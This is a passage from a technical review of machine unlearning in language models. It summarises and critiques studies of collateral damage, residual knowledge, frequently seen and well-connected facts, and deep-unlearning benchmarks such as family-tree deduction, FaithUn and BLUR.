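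The other two algorithms were much milder. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a form of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the unwanted text becomes less likely. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own predictions, with the unwanted tokens made less likely. With these methods, perplexity on the forget set rose by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65, compared with 12.85 for Qwen under gradient ascent. The order of the three distances stayed the same. Because the milder methods also caused less forgetting, these figures do not show that they are more selective.

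Su and colleagues also report that damage varied by a factor of 2.15 between forget sets under identical settings. However, they give the same figure for the ratio between the forget set and the distant topics (5.20 divided by 2.42), so it is unclear how much the choice of forget set mattered.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

The researchers then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. Let $r_s$ be the factor by which unlearning raises the perplexity of a set of passages $s$. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, the quantity to predict was

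$$\rho=\frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}$$

A value of 0 means the evaluation set was unharmed, and 1 means it was harmed as much as the target. The researchers trained three kinds of statistical model on 80 features of the two texts, such as their length, vocabulary and similarity of meaning. To check that these models had not just learned which topics were fragile, they tested each one on topics absent from its training data, first by leaving out one of nine topics at a time and then with a tenth topic set aside from the start.

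The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in $\rho$ that the predictions explained. Each row is for the statistical model that did best on the nine topics, because someone using the method in practice could not choose a model by its results on the tenth.

| Unlearned model | Algorithm | Nine topics, each left out in turn | Tenth topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
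| Llama | NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

These are useful predictions from text alone, but it is less certain how well they rank the risks. The paper reports rank correlations for UNDIAL of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 on Llama in another, without explaining the difference.

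The strongest single predictor of damage was the distance between the average meanings of the two sets, as computed by a small, separate language model. Damage was greater when the sets were closer. This distance mostly measures content overlap. An engineer can use it to identify neighbouring topics at risk, but not to tell whether the two topics share weights.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared text-based and internal predictors directly in *PrivUn*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on news articles and emails from the company Enron, then unlearned a fifth of the personal details in the emails, such as people's addresses. Before unlearning, the model gave the right detail for 14.5% of direct questions. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0.5% for the targeted fifth and 0.4% for the other four fifths. The other details are about different people, but all the questions followed one template,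 and the model may have learned to stop answering questions of that form. This would fit Peleg and colleagues' results for questions that only looked like the forgotten ones.

Chen and colleagues then tested what predicted the size of the drop for each untargeted detail. A person's position in the network of who emailed whom had a correlation of −0.05 with the drop. Similarity of hidden states had a correlation of at most 0.36. The inner product of gradients, which should govern small steps according to the linear theory, had a correlation of up to 0.73 under gradient ascent and 0.55 under NPO.

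In the editing experiments, by contrast, hidden states predicted changes better than gradients did, probably because those edits rewrote only a few layers, whereas unlearning changes the whole network. The inner product also depends on the length of the gradients, which the cosine used in the editing studies ignores, and almost any change to the weights has a larger effect on a fact with a long gradient.

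### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

Researchers often check for collateral damage with a general benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for losses that such benchmarks miss. They made one model forget 50 harmful answers about topics such as drugs and weapons, using three methods based on gradient ascent or NPO. They also used a published model that had been made to forget hazardous biology with RMU, a method that distorts the activations the forget set produces.

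Researchers wrote harmless questions based on keywords from the forget sets, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. A grade of 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible answer. None of the original models' answers to these questions received a 1.

| Method | MMLU before and after | Adjacent questions graded 1 | Questions found by search graded 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers (LLMU) | 53.5%, 51.2% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
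| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs | 53.5%, 51.6% | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPO with training on retained data | 53.5%, 53.6% | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 45.7% | 98.7% |

To find the questions in the last column, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train another model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They kept only the questions that earned the highest reward, so the 98.7% measures how well the search worked, not how often an ordinary question would fail. The adjacent questions are better evidence of damage because the researchers wrote them without reference to the unlearned models. For example, RMU's model gave no coherent answer to one question about how virology relates to other sciences.

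Choosing the right option in an exam is also easier than writing an answer, so some of these failures may reflect a loss of fluency on certain topics rather than a loss of facts. The general benchmarks did show some damage, as the LLMU model's score on a test of open-ended conversation fell from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 10.

Repairing the damage proved difficult. When Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model to match the original model's answers to the failed harmless questions, the answers recovered, but the rate of harmful responses rose from zero to 90%. Ordinary training on the same questions raised that rate to only 10%. Unlearning must have left much of what the model needed for the harmful behaviour, since training on harmless material could restore it so readily. Ko and colleagues also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. After three rounds,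 28% of the adjacent questions still failed, and each new search found more failures.

### Facts that the model has seen often

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, asked whether facts that appear often in the training data are harder to remove. They trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing the models one group's biographies ten times as often as the rest, in varied wordings. They then used gradient ascent on questions to make the models unlearn facts such as each person's employer, while training on questions about other people to limit the damage.

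In the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both the frequent and the infrequent group. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a biography to complete, it still supplied the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group. With questions alone, the two groups would have appeared equally forgotten.

The gap between answering questions and completing biographies also widened as models grew from 20 million to 210 million weights, with larger models no longer answering the questions but retaining more of the biographies. Training a model to answer "I don't know" barely affected the underlying facts, since biography completion never fell below 98%.

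The associative memory in the theory section suggests why repeated facts are harder to remove. Storing the same pair ten times makes it ten times as strong, and subtracting it once leaves nine tenths of that strength. In a trained network, later repetitions add less because the corrections shrink as predictions improve, but a frequent fact should still have a wider margin. Varied wordings also store the fact under several slightly different keys, and unlearning with questions may reach only some of them.

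Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts in OLMo 7B, whose training data are public. They counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared within 200 tokens of each other, and compared groups whose typical counts differed at least a hundredfold. The model unlearned rare facts faster and more completely. Where it did stop producing the frequent facts, it could still identify them as true almost as well as before.

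The difference between producing and recognizing answers also appeared in knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. OLMo's written answers to unrelated questions got worse while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady. This may partly explain why benchmarks missed so much of the damage in Ko and colleagues' experiments.

### What remains readable in the activations

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for traces of unlearned material in models' activations, without generating any text. They made three models forget some of a set of fictional authors, then trained linear probes to tell from the activations whether a question concerned a forgotten author or a retained one.

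They used one probe on the original model and one on the unlearned model, and required the two to agree. The information about the label that both can recover is what they call residual knowledge. It can be at most one bit, since the label is a yes or a no. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model the results were:

| Method | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 0.32 |
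| NPO | 0.26 |
| SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 0.002 |

Retraining serves as a control. Its near-zero result means that the questions about forgotten authors were not recognizable from their wording alone, so the higher figures must come from what the first model had learned.

But the probes detect only whether a question belongs to the forget set. A model's activations might still distinguish a familiar author's name even if the model has lost the author's date of birth. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested for membership and not for particular attributes. They also found that unlearning was easier to reverse by fine-tuning in models with more residual knowledge, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71.

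The relearning tests in *PrivUn* partly match this ranking. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, the model unlearned by gradient ascent gave about 54% of the targeted personal details, the RMU model 18%, and a model that had never seen them 13%. NPO did no better than gradient ascent, at 57%. RMU removed the details more deeply, but it also lowered the model's score on questions about the news from 27.4 to 8.4.

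### A correlation that changes sign

In the study of Harry Potter mentioned at the start, Shah and colleagues asked whether a fact's connections predict its survival. They built a second graph from Wikipedia articles about United States senators who served between 2000 and 2010, with 1,550 entities and 53,835 links. Their score for a prompt $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n\in x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,h(n)}$$

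where $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt names entity $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest of a set of central entities. A prompt that names one central character scores 1. If it also names someone two links away from any central character, it scores 1.72.

The researchers gave four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, 1,200 prompts on each subject. Each model answered in its original state, after WHP, and after GA+KL. WHP trains a model to continue the prompts with generic text. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained data. Language models then judged how factual the answers were.

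Before unlearning, higher-scoring prompts got more factual answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL it was negative for every model and both subjects, at −0.14 to −0.25.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to how deeply each method changes the model. In their view, WHP suppresses the model's answers but leaves the paths to the facts intact, so well-connected facts remain easier to recall. GA+KL damages the weights themselves. A well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so those weights are damaged again each time the procedure targets one of the others, and they conclude that this makes the fact more vulnerable to forgetting.

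Their own regression doesn't support the first half of that conclusion. It estimates how the odds of a factual answer depend on the score in each condition, and how much each method reduced those odds can be calculated from its coefficients. The last two columns below compare prompts one unit below and one unit above the average score, on what appears to be a standardized scale.

| Method | Slope of log-odds against score | Odds divided by, low score | Odds divided by, high score |
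|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.89 | | |
| WHP | +0.27 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| GA+KL | −0.57 | 1.8 | 33 |

High-scoring prompts lost more under both methods. After WHP they still drew more factual answers than low-scoring prompts because they had started so far ahead. The change of sign could therefore come from a single effect that is stronger under GA+KL, rather than from two kinds of forgetting.

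### Whether the connections cause the effect

To test for causation, the researchers rewrote prompts to change their scores while trying to keep their meaning. They took 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts from each subject and compared the share of factual content before and after rewriting.

| Rewriting | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Names added to low-scoring prompts | 11% to 69% | 13% to 4% |
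| Names removed from high-scoring prompts | 74% to 12% | 37% to 62% |

All four changes go in the direction the correlations predict, and Shah and colleagues take this as their central evidence that entanglement shapes what survives. But rewriting a prompt doesn't change how a fact is entangled in the weights. The score also depends on the prompt's wording. For one Harry Potter question, it ranged from 1.4 to 71 across versions phrased as a plain question, an emotional appeal, an argument and an appeal to authority.

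Adding names also gives the model more information. One low-scoring prompt mentioned that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during a battle. The rewritten version named the spell, two of the friends, a house and the battle, which would make it easier for any reader to continue it with something true. Another prompt, which named five characters and a room, became a sentence about several students in a hidden room, which hardly identifies a fact. The researchers used a similarity score to check that the meaning had survived, but the rewrites changed how much information the prompts gave as well as their connections.

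The published instructions for the judges also included only the model's response, without the prompt or a correct answer. A response full of true statements about Harry Potter could therefore count as factual even if it didn't answer the prompt.

Some results are hard to reconcile with the score having a causal effect. After GA+KL, the high-scoring prompts started at 37% and the low-scoring ones at 13%, whereas a negative correlation would suggest the opposite. The changes are also very large for a score whose correlation with recall after unlearning never exceeded 0.33. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average score of the four phrasings, yet after GA+KL they produced more factual answers than plain questions in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 17 points.

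A simpler explanation for the two results under GA+KL is that the model learns to avoid its usual continuations after the central characters' names, which presumably appear constantly in the forget set. A prompt with many of these names would then trigger the suppression more strongly, and a prompt without them would not trigger it. In that case, the results would reflect how the model detects the forbidden topic, regardless of which weights its facts share.

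A better test would compare facts with different connections while keeping the number of names in each prompt the same. It would also check whether the graph reflects anything inside the model, for instance by comparing gradients, since in Chen and colleagues' experiment a graph of email contacts did not predict forgetting at all.

### Whether well-connected facts are harder to remove

Several of these results on frequent, popular or well-connected facts seem to disagree. Krishnan and colleagues found frequent facts harder to remove. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular entities are harder to remove from larger models, which often lose related knowledge in the process, whereas rare facts can be removed with few side effects. But Shah and colleagues' best-connected prompts did worst after GA+KL.

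Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Krishnan and colleagues' smallest model answered questions about frequently and rarely mentioned people equally badly, and a difference between the two groups appeared only when it completed biographies. Shah and colleagues had no comparable second test, so the facts that seemed most thoroughly forgotten after GA+KL may still have been accessible through another kind of test.

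How often a fact appears is also different from how connected it is. The invented biographies that Krishnan and colleagues repeated gained no new links to other people. Repetition should widen a fact's margin, while links expose it to updates aimed at its neighbours. Suppose a connected fact has a margin of 2 and an isolated fact a margin of 1, and that unlearning either one directly lowers its margin by 1.5. Then the isolated fact is lost and the connected one survives. Now suppose the model unlearns the whole topic, and each of 99 other updates lowers the connected fact's margin by a further 0.05 and the isolated fact's by 0.005. The connected fact ends at about −4.5 and the isolated one at about −1, so the connected fact now has the lower margin.

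On this account, a well-connected fact is hard to remove alone but easy to remove along with everything connected to it. This would fit the general pattern, since Shah and colleagues removed a whole subject at once. However, none of these experiments varied the size of the forget set while measuring connections inside the model.

The models' training histories also differed. Shah and colleagues first fine-tuned most of their models on the material to be forgotten, whereas OLMo had learned its facts in ordinary pretraining. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026) found that an extra round of training on the forget data made forgetting smoother and preserved 10% to 50% more of the other knowledge, while unlearning directly from a pretrained model was unstable.

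There is more agreement about the damage to other facts. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced which connections between components the model used for each fact. They scored a fact as difficult if its pattern resembled that of facts that had survived a trial run of unlearning. Across four methods, forget sets of difficult facts scored 43.7 for forgetting, compared with 61.1 for easy ones. The model also kept less of its other knowledge, scoring 64.3 compared with 68.0. If the difficult facts had only needed stronger unlearning, less forgetting should have come with less damage. Cheng and colleagues attribute the result to entanglement, but they measured the depth of the pathways, not how many other facts used them.

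Popular facts may also be more likely to be damaged when something else is the target, as Zhang and colleagues found when they taught models false answers in the FACTPROP experiments. A fact can thus be hard to remove, and forcing it out can damage other facts, yet it can still be among the first lost when an engineer targets a neighbouring fact.

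## Benchmarks in which the facts to forget and to keep overlap

Even if a model stored each fact in separate weights, as a database stores rows, some requests to forget would be hard to carry out because it would be unclear which facts to delete. A newspaper might want a model to forget its article about an earthquake, but the earthquake is a public event that the model should still know about. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has to forget how to make biological weapons and is then asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which can be used as a medicine or a weapon, so the question could belong to either the forget set or the retain set. A deleted fact may also follow from facts that the model keeps.

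*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the newspaper's problem. Its sets of documents present common material in different styles, with some facts in every set and others in only one. A good method for removing one set makes the model forget that set's wording and the facts found only there but keep the shared facts, as retraining on the other sets would. The researchers scored nine methods on seven measures. Most methods removed the text itself, which would be enough to pass a test of verbatim copying, but they often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

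### A family tree in six rows

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use an invented family in which Camila Flores and Xavier Ross are the parents of Wyatt Ross. A database could describe this family in six rows:

| Row | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camila | child | Wyatt |
| 2 | Wyatt | mother | Camila |
| 3 | Camila | husband | Xavier |
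| 4 | Xavier | wife | Camila |
| 5 | Wyatt | father | Xavier |
| 6 | Xavier | child | Wyatt |

Suppose someone asks an engineer to delete row 1. Row 2 is the same relation in reverse, so it must be deleted too. But rows 3 and 5 still show that Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, and most readers would conclude that Camila is Wyatt's mother. To prevent this, the engineer must also delete either the marriage (rows 3 and 4) or Xavier's fatherhood (rows 5 and 6). Deleting row 3 alone isn't enough, because row 4 implies it. Forgetting one relation therefore requires deleting four of the six rows, and there are two equally small sets to choose from.

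The request does not determine which way is right, or whether either is. Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, so the two remaining facts make it likely, but not certain, that she is his mother. By the retraining standard, deleting those two facts could even be a mistake, because other documents may mention the marriage and the father.

### Requiring that nobody can deduce the fact

Wu and colleagues adopt the stricter view, which they call deep unlearning. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $U$ the facts it loses, and $\Omega(K\setminus U,R)$ everything that follows from the remaining facts under a set of rules $R$. The model has deeply unlearned fact $k$ if

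$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,R)$$

A set of deletions is minimal if restoring any part of it would make $k$ deducible again. The family tree has two minimal sets, rows 1 to 4 and rows 1, 2, 5 and 6. To score a method, the researchers take the minimal set $U^*$ that it came closest to removing:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^*|}$$

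Accuracy is the share of the other facts that survive. A method that removed rows 1, 2 and 3 would have a recall of 0.75 and an accuracy of 1, but the target could still be deduced from rows 4 and 5. Whenever true recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced, because deletions that block every deduction must contain a minimal set.

The benchmark has 400 family relations and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules for deducing relations from one another, such as "the child of my husband is my child". Researchers fine-tuned four models on these facts and tried to remove 55 relations, one at a time. Making a single relation impossible to deduce from the remaining facts could require removing more than ten facts.

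Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss elsewhere. But no method reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping an accuracy of 0.8 on average. The table shows three methods on Llama 3 8B. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits to the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

| Method | Accuracy when recall is at least 0.8 | Recall when accuracy is at least 0.8 |
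|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Task vector | 0.63 | 0.48 |

NPO narrowly ranks first when the priority is forgetting, but last when the priority is keeping most of the model's knowledge.

A database could score 1 on both measures, because accuracy leaves out the facts that must be removed to fulfil the request. The benchmark therefore separates the loss that the request requires from the further damage done by the method. High recall is limited evidence that a method follows the logic of the family tree. The family questions all resemble "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?", so a method that indiscriminately damaged answers to questions of this form would also remove many supporting facts. The results for gradient ascent suggest that this may happen. When it reached high recall in the two Llama models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts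 but only about 60% of the family relations.

### Deductions from real facts

Real knowledge rarely comes with exact rules, so *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses a second language model as a judge instead. The researchers collect facts that the unlearned model still affirms and that connect the target fact's subject to its object in up to three steps. The judge then rates from 0 to 5 how confidently it can infer the target from these facts. The effectiveness score is the average fraction by which unlearning lowers this rating, so 1 means the judge can no longer infer any target and 0 means no change.

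In most of the settings tested, effectiveness was at least 20% lower than when the judge saw only the target fact. The order of the methods changed in some settings, including this one, in which the researchers unlearned plain sentences from Llama 3 8B using LoRA:

| Method | Target fact only | With supporting facts |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 0.211 | 0.033 |
| NPO | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.154 | 0.030 |
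| Gradient ascent | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| Random labels | 0.027 | 0.017 |

SCRUB trains a model to match its original outputs on retained data and depart from them on the forget set. SCRUB ranks first on the direct test, but when supporting facts are also counted, gradient ascent moves from fourth place to first and NPO falls from second to last. All of these methods come close to failing, however. With Qwen2.5 7B in the same setting, the scores were mostly higher and the order did not change.

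Some methods did much better, but they usually damaged neighbouring facts. With full training on questions instead of sentences, NegGrad+ scored 0.904 on Llama, but only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

The judge's ratings also depend on how much evidence it requires for an inference. In one example, a model had apparently forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge still inferred it because the model linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner. These links make the commission plausible, but an owner can hire many architects. In a check on 50 facts, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with human ratings, but the human raters had the same instructions and may have accepted the same kind of guess.

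*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) introduces DUMIC, a method for choosing which supporting facts to remove. DUMIC searches the model for chains of facts that imply the target, then finds the set of facts that breaks every chain with the lowest total confidence, as measured by how sure the model is of each fact. This is the minimum cut problem from graph theory. If a model were 60% sure of Camila's marriage and 90% sure of Wyatt's father, DUMIC would remove the marriage and keep the father, regardless of which fact mattered more to the people concerned.

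The researchers tested it on 100 facts from Harry Potter, chosen because they had the most supporting chains. They scored each chain by how much unlearning reduced the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact, but counted the chain as fully broken if any of its facts failed outright. The table shows results for NPO combined with training on retained data.

| Forget set | Chains broken, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby answers unchanged | Chains broken, Gemma4-31B | Nearby answers unchanged |
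|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

In Qwen, the cut broke nearly as many chains as removing all the support, with far less damage. It worked less well in Gemma, probably because the search missed more chains there. The search found 1,376 valid chains in Gemma, whereas a graph built from the novels gave 2,794. For Qwen, the figures were 2,618 and 3,197.

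The first row is harder to interpret. Forgetting only the targets already broke many chains, and with plain gradient ascent the Qwen score was 0.80. Some targets may have been links in one another's chains. The other breaks must be collateral damage, which the score counts as success. A method that damages facts indiscriminately can therefore appear to forget deeply, and only the separate measure of nearby answers shows the damage.

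### Erasing too little and too much

Wang and colleagues point out that deep unlearning traces a fact back to its premises, whereas tests of knowledge editing usually follow it forward to its consequences. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) apply the forward test to unlearning in *FaithUn*. If a model has to forget that Tom Cruise is a US citizen, it should also stop answering which continent his country is in. But it should still know that Andy Warhol was a US citizen, which is a separate fact with the same answer. *FaithUn* calls unlearning superficial if it leaves connected knowledge in place or removes unconnected knowledge.

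In this benchmark, two questions are connected if answering them requires a common fact. Cruise's birthplace is a different fact from his citizenship, so a model that loses his birthplace when made to forget his citizenship has forgotten too much. By the deduction standard, his birth in New York State is evidence of his citizenship, so the model might have to forget it too. The two benchmarks can therefore score the same change in a model in opposite ways.

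FaithUn has 664 basic questions about 200 famous people, along with paraphrases, questions that require two facts, and questions with the same answer about someone or something else. The researchers made models forget 5% of the basic questions and stopped once accuracy on them had fallen to 33%, the level of chance with three options. The results for Gemma-2 9B were:

| Method | Paraphrases of forgotten questions | Other basic questions | Same-answer questions |
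|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.9% | 89.9% | 86.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 29.3% | 40.5% | 30.6% |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 45.5% | 83.8% | 68.5% |
| KLUE | 40.4% | 89.8% | 81.5% |

Gradient ascent did best on the paraphrases, but it also reduced accuracy on the same-answer questions to about chance. This suggests that it taught the model to avoid certain answers whatever the question.

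The results on the two-fact questions are similar, although the published score makes this hard to see. That score averages the error rate on questions connected to the forget set with the accuracy on questions connected to other facts. A model that does equally well on both groups scores 50, whether it remembers everything or nothing. Gradient ascent scored 50.5, so its accuracy on the two groups differed by only about one point. KLUE, the researchers' own method, scored 60.5, so its accuracy was about 21 points higher on the questions connected to other facts.

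KLUE updates only the 5% of MLP neurons that seem to matter for a particular question, after discounting those that promote its answer in unrelated questions. Updating random neurons did worse, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that localization helps little. But KLUE also stops training on each question once the model has forgotten it. In the 2-billion-weight Gemma, this rule protected same-answer facts more than choosing the neurons did. Dropping the rule lowered accuracy on those facts from 74.7% to 63.0%, while updating all the neurons lowered it only to 68.5%.

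### Prompts that mix both kinds of question

A model may handle forbidden and permitted questions well when they are asked separately, yet fail when both appear in one prompt. Hu and colleagues tested this in BLUR by combining, for example, a question about Harry Potter with one about a different fantasy series. The model succeeds if it refuses the first and answers the second. *SEPS*, by Jeung, Yoon and No, also measures forgetting and retention within a single prompt.

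BLUR measures the share of words that appear in the same order in the unlearned model's response and in the original model's answer to the permitted question alone. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, this overlap was 0.31 when the permitted question was asked alone and 0.14 when it followed a forbidden one. For a set of questions about celebrities, the overlap fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Newer methods often did no better than gradient ascent.

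Unlearning probably does not account for the whole drop. Hu and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the original model, but in their example its answer also changed. It began with prime numbers and remainders when asked about Euler's theorem alone, but with a number's distinct prime factors when a question about a virus came first. The two answers share few words, so overlap would have fallen even for a model that had forgotten nothing.

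Another BLUR test avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. It replaces a wrong option in an ordinary exam question with a term from the forbidden topic, such as the name of a viral enzyme in a question about algebra. After unlearning on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the RMU model had the highest reported accuracy on the original questions, at 61.0%, and the lowest on the altered ones, at 49.7%. The gradient ascent model's accuracy rose slightly, from 57.8% to 58.5%, perhaps because unlearning had made it unlikely to choose the forbidden term.

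Researchers also have not agreed on how a model should answer the part of a mixed prompt that asks about forgotten facts. Hu and colleagues note that a retrained model might invent an answer, whereas saying "I don't know" could reveal that someone had removed information. Benchmarks would favour different methods depending on whether they reward similarity to a retrained model or honest refusal.

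### What answers can reveal about storage

These tests can show that a model still reveals a fact, or that it has lost something it should have kept, but they are much less informative about why. If a model forgets Warhol's citizenship along with Cruise's, the two facts may share weights, or the model may have learned to avoid "United States" as an answer. If it can still infer that Camila is Wyatt's mother, the weights that encode that relation may be intact, or the model may be combining two other facts.

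The outcome can also vary when the facts and their logical connections stay the same. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes models given their earlier training in six different orders. Unlearning suppressed the targeted wording in all six cases, but it suppressed paraphrases in only two. A benchmark score therefore depends on the particular model and its training history as well as on the facts.

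*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) proposes a standard that does not depend on what a model says. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when the weights give no help in working out the answer. Output tests can prove that a model falls short of this standard, but a finite set of questions cannot prove that it meets it.

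Even this standard does not measure whether facts share weights. If every row of the family tree had its own weights, a model that kept rows 3 and 5 would still hold information about Wyatt's mother. To tell whether facts are linked by implication or by shared weights, researchers have to intervene on the weights.

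## Experiments that vary the training data

Researchers can change the training data and see whether forgetting becomes harder, which is simpler than intervening on a model's weights. If entanglement causes collateral damage, the damage should grow when the data to forget are more similar to the data to keep, or when the training text links the two.

### Forget sets with more or less overlap

Zhao and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind, on image classifiers. Their entanglement score is the spread within the forget set and the retained data divided by the distance between the two. They had no direct way to build a forget set with a chosen score, so they ranked images by a different measure instead. They trained a classifier on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as ships and dogs, and ranked the photographs by how far their activations lay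 from the overall average. The 3,000 farthest became the low-entanglement set, and two more groups of 3,000 from further down the ranking became the medium and high sets. The average scores of the three sets were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

To grade an unlearned model $u$, they compared its accuracy $a$ with that of a model $r$ retrained without the forget set $S$:

$$\text{ToW}=\big(1-|a_u(S)-a_r(S)|\big)\big(1-|a_u(R)-a_r(R)|\big)\big(1-|a_u(T)-a_r(T)|\big)$$

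Here $R$ is the retain set, $T$ is a set of new test images, and ToW stands for "tug-of-war". A perfect match scores 1, and a model loses points for forgetting too much or too little.

| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| SCRUB | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Further training on retained images | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
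| Gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Random labels | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Every method did worse on the high set than on the low one. The two methods at the bottom of the table train the model to assign wrong classes to the forgotten images, and SalUn does so by changing only the weights that matter most for those images. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training also affects retained images with similar activations. Training the model to classify a forgotten ship as a frog would make it classify a similar retained ship as a frog too, which would lower accuracy on the retain set.

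Their detailed results don't fit this explanation well, because SalUn and the random-label method both failed mainly by forgetting too much. SalUn's accuracy on the retained images was 91.4% with the low set and almost 100% with the high set, so it damaged them less as entanglement rose. Its score fell because accuracy on the forgotten images dropped to 41%, far below the retrained model's 77%. With random labels, accuracy on the retained images fell only from 95% to 92%, while accuracy on the forgotten ones fell to 32%.

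Relabelling was not always the most sensitive approach either. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SalUn's score in one classifier fell from 0.92 on the low set to 0.58 on the high set, but the score for gradient ascent fell further, from 0.90 to 0.48.

### Memorized images

Zhao and colleagues tested a second possible source of difficulty, memorization. The memorization score of an image is the probability that a model trained on all the data predicts the image's label, minus the same probability for a model trained without that image. A typical photograph of a ship scores near 0, because a model can learn to recognize it from the other ships. A mislabelled photograph can score near 1, because a model predicts the wrong label only after training on the photograph with that label.

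The researchers built three more forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images each, one with the lowest memorization scores, one with scores nearest 0.5, and one with the highest. Gradient ascent scored 0.94, 0.74 and 0.33 on these sets, and most other methods also got worse as memorization rose. Retraining without an image changes little if the model has not memorized it, so the original model scored 0.99 on the first set without any unlearning. The relabelling methods improved as memorization rose, with SalUn going from 0.77 on the least memorized images to 0.89 on the most memorized. A retrained model usually gets the most memorized images wrong too, so aggressive forgetting is correct for them.

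This suggested using different methods for different images. For a forget set that mixed all three kinds, the researchers left the least memorized images alone, used further training on the retained data for the middle group, and used SalUn for the most memorized. This combination scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method applied to the whole set.

The results on the memorization sets also suggest that the entanglement score is a poor general measure of how hard a set will be to forget, though it can rank forget sets built in the same way. The least memorized set had a score of about 21,000, thirteen times that of the "high" set in the first experiment, yet all seven algorithms tested on both did better on the least memorized set. A forget set drawn from many classes has almost the same average as the rest of the data, so its score is very high even if every image is clearly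 clustered with others of its class.

### New facts that damage old ones

An associative-memory model by Kaplan and colleagues predicts that forgetting grows with the overlap between keys. The researchers tested this prediction by teaching language models new facts, instead of removing old ones, and counting what the models forgot.

They first sorted real facts, such as which country a place is in, by asking Qwen2.5-1.5B about each one with many prompts. Facts it always got right counted as known, and facts it never got right counted as unknown. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts they had left out of the training data.

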